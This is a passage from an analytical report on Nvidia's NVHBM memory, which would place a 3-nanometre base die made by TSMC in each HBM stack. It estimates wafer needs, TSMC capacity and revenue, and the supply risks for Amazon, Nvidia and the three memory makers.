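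Some coverage, including Counterpoint Research's, is more definite. The full headline of StorageReview's *NVIDIA NVHBM Moves the Memory Controller Into the HBM Stack* describes Trainium4 as "First in Line", but the article links the chip only to NVLink Fusion.

The timing is weak evidence against Trainium4 using NVHBM. According to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman previewed Trainium4 in December 2025, at the event where AWS presented Trainium3, and promised higher bandwidth and deep integration with Nvidia's rack-scale systems. An XPU designed for NVHBM cannot use standard HBM without a redesign, so Amazon would have had to choose NVHBM while it was still designing the chip, probably well before August. Nvidia may have shown Amazon its plans privately in time for that, but if Trainium4 already depended on NVHBM, Nvidia would have had good reason to advertise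 it. A later Trainium chip, or a later version of Trainium4, seems at least as likely to use NVHBM.

Among Nvidia's own GPUs, the best candidate for NVHBM is Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Before Nvidia announced NVHBM, TrendForce and Wccftech's *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU* both forecast that Feynman would arrive in 2028 with custom HBM. The day after the Seoul report, HardverFokusz.hu's *Saját NVHBM memóriát fejleszt az NVIDIA* (2026) described NVHBM as memory for Feynman. This is a reasonable guess from a small site, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. By 2028 Nvidia could also base its custom memory on HBM5, with a new base die made on a different process. Feynman would then still use custom memory, but not the 3-nanometre die in the October report.

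Rubin Ultra, which comes before Feynman, is a weaker candidate for NVHBM. In August, TrendForce listed the memory options Nvidia was weighing for it, and all of them were standard HBM4 or HBM4E.

In 2025, TrendForce forecast custom HBM4E with a 3-nanometre base die for the second half of 2027 through 2028. An advanced logic wafer takes several months to make, and stacking, testing and assembly follow, so TSMC would have to start the base wafers by about spring 2027 for accelerators to ship at the end of that year. Production will therefore most likely start small, with an Amazon chip in late 2027 or 2028, and reach much larger volumes only if Nvidia uses the same base die with its own GPUs.

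### Wafers for ten million stacks

Nobody has published an order size, so this estimate assumes 10 million stacks for illustration only. Amazon's Trainium3 has four HBM stacks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*, and TechInsights (2025) found eight on Nvidia's Blackwell GPU. Ten million stacks would supply 2.5 million accelerators with four stacks each, or 1.25 million with eight.

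The number of dies that fit on a round wafer is roughly

dies per wafer = π(d/2)² ÷ S − πd ÷ √(2S)

where d is the diameter of the wafer and S the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge.

Nvidia has not published the size of its base die, but a base die has to be about as large as the stack above it, and SK Hynix's HBM4 covers 140.8 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has the area of about 502 dies that size, and subtracting about 56 lost at the edge leaves 446. Ten million base dies would need about 22,400 wafers if every die worked, and about 28,000 if 80% did. A die 10% larger would raise both wafer counts by about 11%.

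The 28,000 wafers would be enough to start ten million stacks, but some stacks fail during bonding. At the 82% stack yield from the earlier example, ten million finished stacks would take about 34,000 wafers.

TSMC does not publish capacity by process. The best available figure for its 3-nanometre capacity is 160,000 to 175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, from TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). 界面新闻's *台积电3纳米制程考虑涨价15%，月产能仍无法满足AI芯片需求* (2026) gives the same range and attributes its account to supply-chain and chip-industry sources. Over a year, that is 1.9 to 2.1 million wafers.

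The table applies the estimate to several volumes, assuming that 80% of the base dies work. None of the rows is a forecast.

| Illustration | Stacks | Base wafers | Share of a year's 3-nanometre capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million accelerators with four stacks each | 4 million | 11,000 | 0.5–0.6% |
| The round number used above | 10 million | 28,000 | 1.3–1.5% |
| 2 million GPUs with eight stacks each | 16 million | 45,000 | 2.1–2.3% |
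| A year at the reported rate of Samsung's HBM4 base-die lines | 65 million | 180,000 | 8.6–9.4% |

AWS says one of its largest clusters can hold a million Trainium chips, according to NAND Research. The recent expansion of Nvidia's partnership with AWS involves two million GPUs, according to StorageReview. The last row uses the estimate of 15,000 wafers a month that 장 reported for Samsung's 4-nanometre lines, to show how much the result would change if Nvidia's approach spread from a few custom accelerators to a large part of the HBM market.

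A rough check against TSMC's revenue suggests that the reported capacity is probably about right. The company took in $46.7 billion in the third quarter, and 3-nanometre chips made up 33% of its wafer revenue, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026), which includes a Chinese transcript of the October earnings call. If all of TSMC's revenue came from wafers, the 3-nanometre share would be $15.4 billion. Three months at the reported capacity would yield 480,000 to 525,000 wafers, so each would have sold for $29,000 to $32,000. The real average must be lower, because TSMC also earns money from packaging and other services, but the result is plausible for such an advanced process.

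### Base dies and processors on the same wafers

A share of 1% or 2% makes NVHBM look trivial for TSMC. Its effect on a single accelerator is much larger.

An accelerator might have two processor dies of 800 square millimetres each and eight memory stacks. A wafer holds about 64 dies of that size, so the two processors use 1/32 of a wafer. The eight base dies use about 1/56. If TSMC makes both on 3 nanometres, the base dies increase the accelerator's use of that process by more than half. Defects would lower this proportion because large dies fail more often than small ones, although designers can make many faulty processors usable by switching off the damaged parts.

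Most of this extra silicon would have little need for a 3-nanometre process, since the controller and link take up only about 5% of the base die in Yogananda and Li's model. For each stack, the change frees about 12 to 17 square millimetres of the processor but uses 141 square millimetres of 3-nanometre wafer. A 12-nanometre base die, like the one in SK Hynix's HBM4, uses none of the scarce 3-nanometre capacity.

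As long as TSMC is short of 3-nanometre wafers, the number needed for base dies is an argument against Nvidia's reported choice. The 22,400 wafers estimated before allowing for defects could instead carry about 1.4 million large processor dies. Nvidia would have to value a uniform base die, and the better memory expected from it, more than those processors.

The conflict would ease if the processors moved to another process. TrendForce reports that Feynman will use TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process, and Wccftech lists the same process with a question mark. If so, Feynman's base dies would not compete with its processors for 3-nanometre capacity. The compute dies in Amazon's Trainium3 reportedly use a 3-nanometre process, but the process for Amazon's first accelerator with NVHBM is unknown.

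### How full the lines are

In mid-September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC was short of 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre capacity and CoWoS packaging. Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple continued to take most of these resources, and that Annapurna had received more 3-nanometre capacity because AWS had been sending more AI chip designs to TSMC for production.

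The companies most interested in NVHBM already have allocations of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity, but Samsung doesn't. If Samsung had to order the base wafers itself, it would be a new customer, and a competitor of TSMC, asking for capacity that Apple and Nvidia also want. Nvidia could solve this by giving up part of its own allocation or by vouching for the order, and Amazon's Annapurna could do the same for its accelerators. TSMC chairman C.C. Wei told investors that TSMC plans capacity with its customers and with its customers' customers, so Nvidia and Amazon would probably take part in the planning whoever paid for the wafers.

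Wei made that remark on TSMC's earnings call of 15 October, three days before the Seoul report. He said demand was still far above supply. Customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, so he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

The 3-nanometre process accounted for 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2025 (TSMC, 2025), 30% in the second quarter of 2026 (TSMC, 2026) and 33% in the third. TSMC's total revenue rose by 41% between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, so its sales of 3-nanometre wafers roughly doubled.

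TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it has reached its target. Wei said the company was making an exception for 3 nanometres. It already had three new factories under way and has now decided to build a fourth:

| 3-nanometre factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| New factory in Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Second factory in Arizona | Third quarter of 2027 |
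| Additional factory in Tainan | First half of 2028 |
| Second factory in Japan | 2028 |

TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and shifting capacity between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. Wei confirmed talks about using capacity at Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, on condition that TSMC runs it.

These dates suit NVHBM fairly well. The first new Tainan factory should open just before the memory could go into volume production, and the other three within about a year of that. If one factory reached an assumed 20,000 wafers a month, base dies for ten million stacks a year would take about 2,300 wafers a month, or 12% of its output. TSMC could make that many, but a new factory needs time to reach full output, and other customers will have reserved much of the capacity. Wei described the expansion as a response to several years of strong demand.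 In his prepared remarks, he attributed that demand to AI accelerators, processors for AI agents, network chips and phones. He did not mention base dies for memory.

TSMC expects the annual capacity of its 2-nanometre family of processes to more than double in 2027. This could relieve some of the pressure on 3-nanometre capacity by letting makers of phones and processors move their newest designs to 2 nanometres. Whether that frees many wafers depends on how quickly AI companies take up the capacity they leave, and Wei's refusal to predict the balance suggests that TSMC does not know.

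A shortage of packaging could limit the use of NVHBM even if base-die wafers were plentiful, because each accelerator would still need CoWoS or a similar technology.

### What TSMC would earn

The 28,000 wafers needed for ten million NVHBM stacks would bring in about $840 million at $30,000 a wafer, a price near the middle of the range that TSMC's revenue implies. This estimate is probably too high, since the method overstates the price. It would add less than half a percent to TSMC's annual revenue, which is $187 billion at the third-quarter rate. For comparison, the midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter forecast is $6.6 billion above its third-quarter revenue. The 65 million stacks in the last row of the table would bring in about $5.4 billion, or 3% of annual revenue.

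Not all of that money would be new. TSMC already sells base dies to SK Hynix, and Micron had chosen it for HBM4E before Nvidia announced NVHBM. From these two, TSMC would gain only the difference in price between a 3-nanometre wafer and whatever they would otherwise have bought. Only Samsung's orders would be entirely new, because it had not planned to use TSMC for its standard HBM4E. If Samsung supplied a third of the ten million stacks, its orders would be worth about $280 million. As long as the 3-nanometre lines are full, TSMC could sell the same wafers to someone else, so its short-term gain from NVHBM might be close to nothing.

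TSMC's better reasons for wanting the work are long-term. It would make the base die in every NVHBM stack, and so earn money from memory, processors and packaging in the same accelerator. It would not have to make DRAM, which needs different equipment and would put it in competition with SK Hynix and Micron, two of its customers.

TSMC's reply to the 3D DRAM rumour in November suggests that the company prefers this position. The rumour came from the American technology publication The Information, according to TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026). Hsiao's *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia* (2026) reported that industry figures in Taiwan thought a large-scale move into DRAM unlikely in the near term.

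Base dies could also keep the 3-nanometre factories busy for longer. The four new ones will open in 2027 and 2028, as the most advanced processors are moving to 2 and 1.6 nanometres. Demand for 3 nanometres looks secure for now, but a factory takes many years to earn back its cost. A base die gains less than a processor from each new process because so much of it is wiring, so a memory maker has little reason to move it again once it works. However, TSMC has many other possible customers for those lines, and this benefit would only become visible if AI demand slowed.

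NVHBM would also add to TSMC's bargaining power. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources saw the October call as an increasingly explicit assertion of the power that TSMC's lead gives it. Wei told investors that TSMC did not intend to leave business to others. TSMC would therefore have good reason to make room for a few thousand NVHBM wafers a month, even at some inconvenience, before Samsung's own foundry could take the business.

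### One foundry behind three memory makers

SK Hynix and Micron were already going to depend on TSMC for HBM4E base dies. According to the October report, Samsung would also do so for one product, and all three would use the same process. The shared process may matter more than the addition of Samsung, because 3-nanometre base dies would come from lines where Nvidia and Apple are already short of wafers, while 12-nanometre dies come from lines that Nvidia's newest GPUs and Apple's newest phone chips do not use. A successful new phone could therefore make AI memory scarcer.

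A small shortfall in base dies would delay the use of a lot of other silicon. Suppose the memory makers plan to build 2.5 million stacks in a quarter and TSMC delivers 20% fewer base dies than they ordered. They could not build 500,000 of those stacks, enough for 62,500 accelerators with eight stacks each. At twelve core dies per stack, six million core dies would have no base die, and any finished processors that needed those stacks would also have to wait.

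Samsung could redirect some of its core dies to standard HBM4E, for which it makes the base dies itself. SK Hynix could also redirect some if the core dies were compatible and its standard HBM4E used a 12-nanometre base die. If SK Hynix's standard version also moved to 3 nanometres, as the Korean press has suggested, the same shortage would affect both products. The XPU designer would be in the worst position, because the redirected memory would not fit its chip.

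The memory makers would also have no other supplier to ask for a quote. The supply-chain sources in 界面新闻's June report expected TSMC to raise 3-nanometre prices by 15% in the second half of 2026, in response to higher costs from its own suppliers. At $30,000 a wafer, a working base die costs about $84, so another rise of that size would add $13. That is little compared with the DRAM in the stack, which would sell for about $730 as ordinary memory at third-quarter prices. Late delivery would cost the memory makers far more than such a price rise.

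The cheapest protection is a stock of base dies. At ten million stacks a year, a three-month supply would take about 7,000 wafers, worth about $210 million at the same assumed price. Three months of DRAM would be worth around $1.8 billion, so it makes sense to stockpile base dies rather than finished stacks. However, TSMC would have to make the extra dies on lines that are already full, and a change to Nvidia's design could make them worthless. They would also have any undiscovered fault that is in the dies already in use.

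TSMC's factories abroad could reduce the danger from an earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan. TSMC should have 3-nanometre production in Arizona from late 2027 and in Japan from 2028. Moving a base die between these sites would take far less work than moving it to another company's process, though Nvidia and the memory makers would still want to test the first wafers from each site. Production abroad costs more, and TSMC may pass some of that cost on to its customers. It expects its overseas factories to lower its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points over the next few years, compared with nearly 2 in 2026.

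NVHBM would probably have little of this protection in its first year or so. The Japanese factory will not have opened, the Arizona one will be new, and TSMC will have few spare wafers to hold in reserve. But orders should also be smallest then, and if Amazon is the only customer, a delay would affect only one company's accelerators. The dependence would become serious if Nvidia moved its own GPUs to the same base die, because a single fault or shortage could then delay both Nvidia's products and the custom chips that cloud companies buy as an alternative to them.
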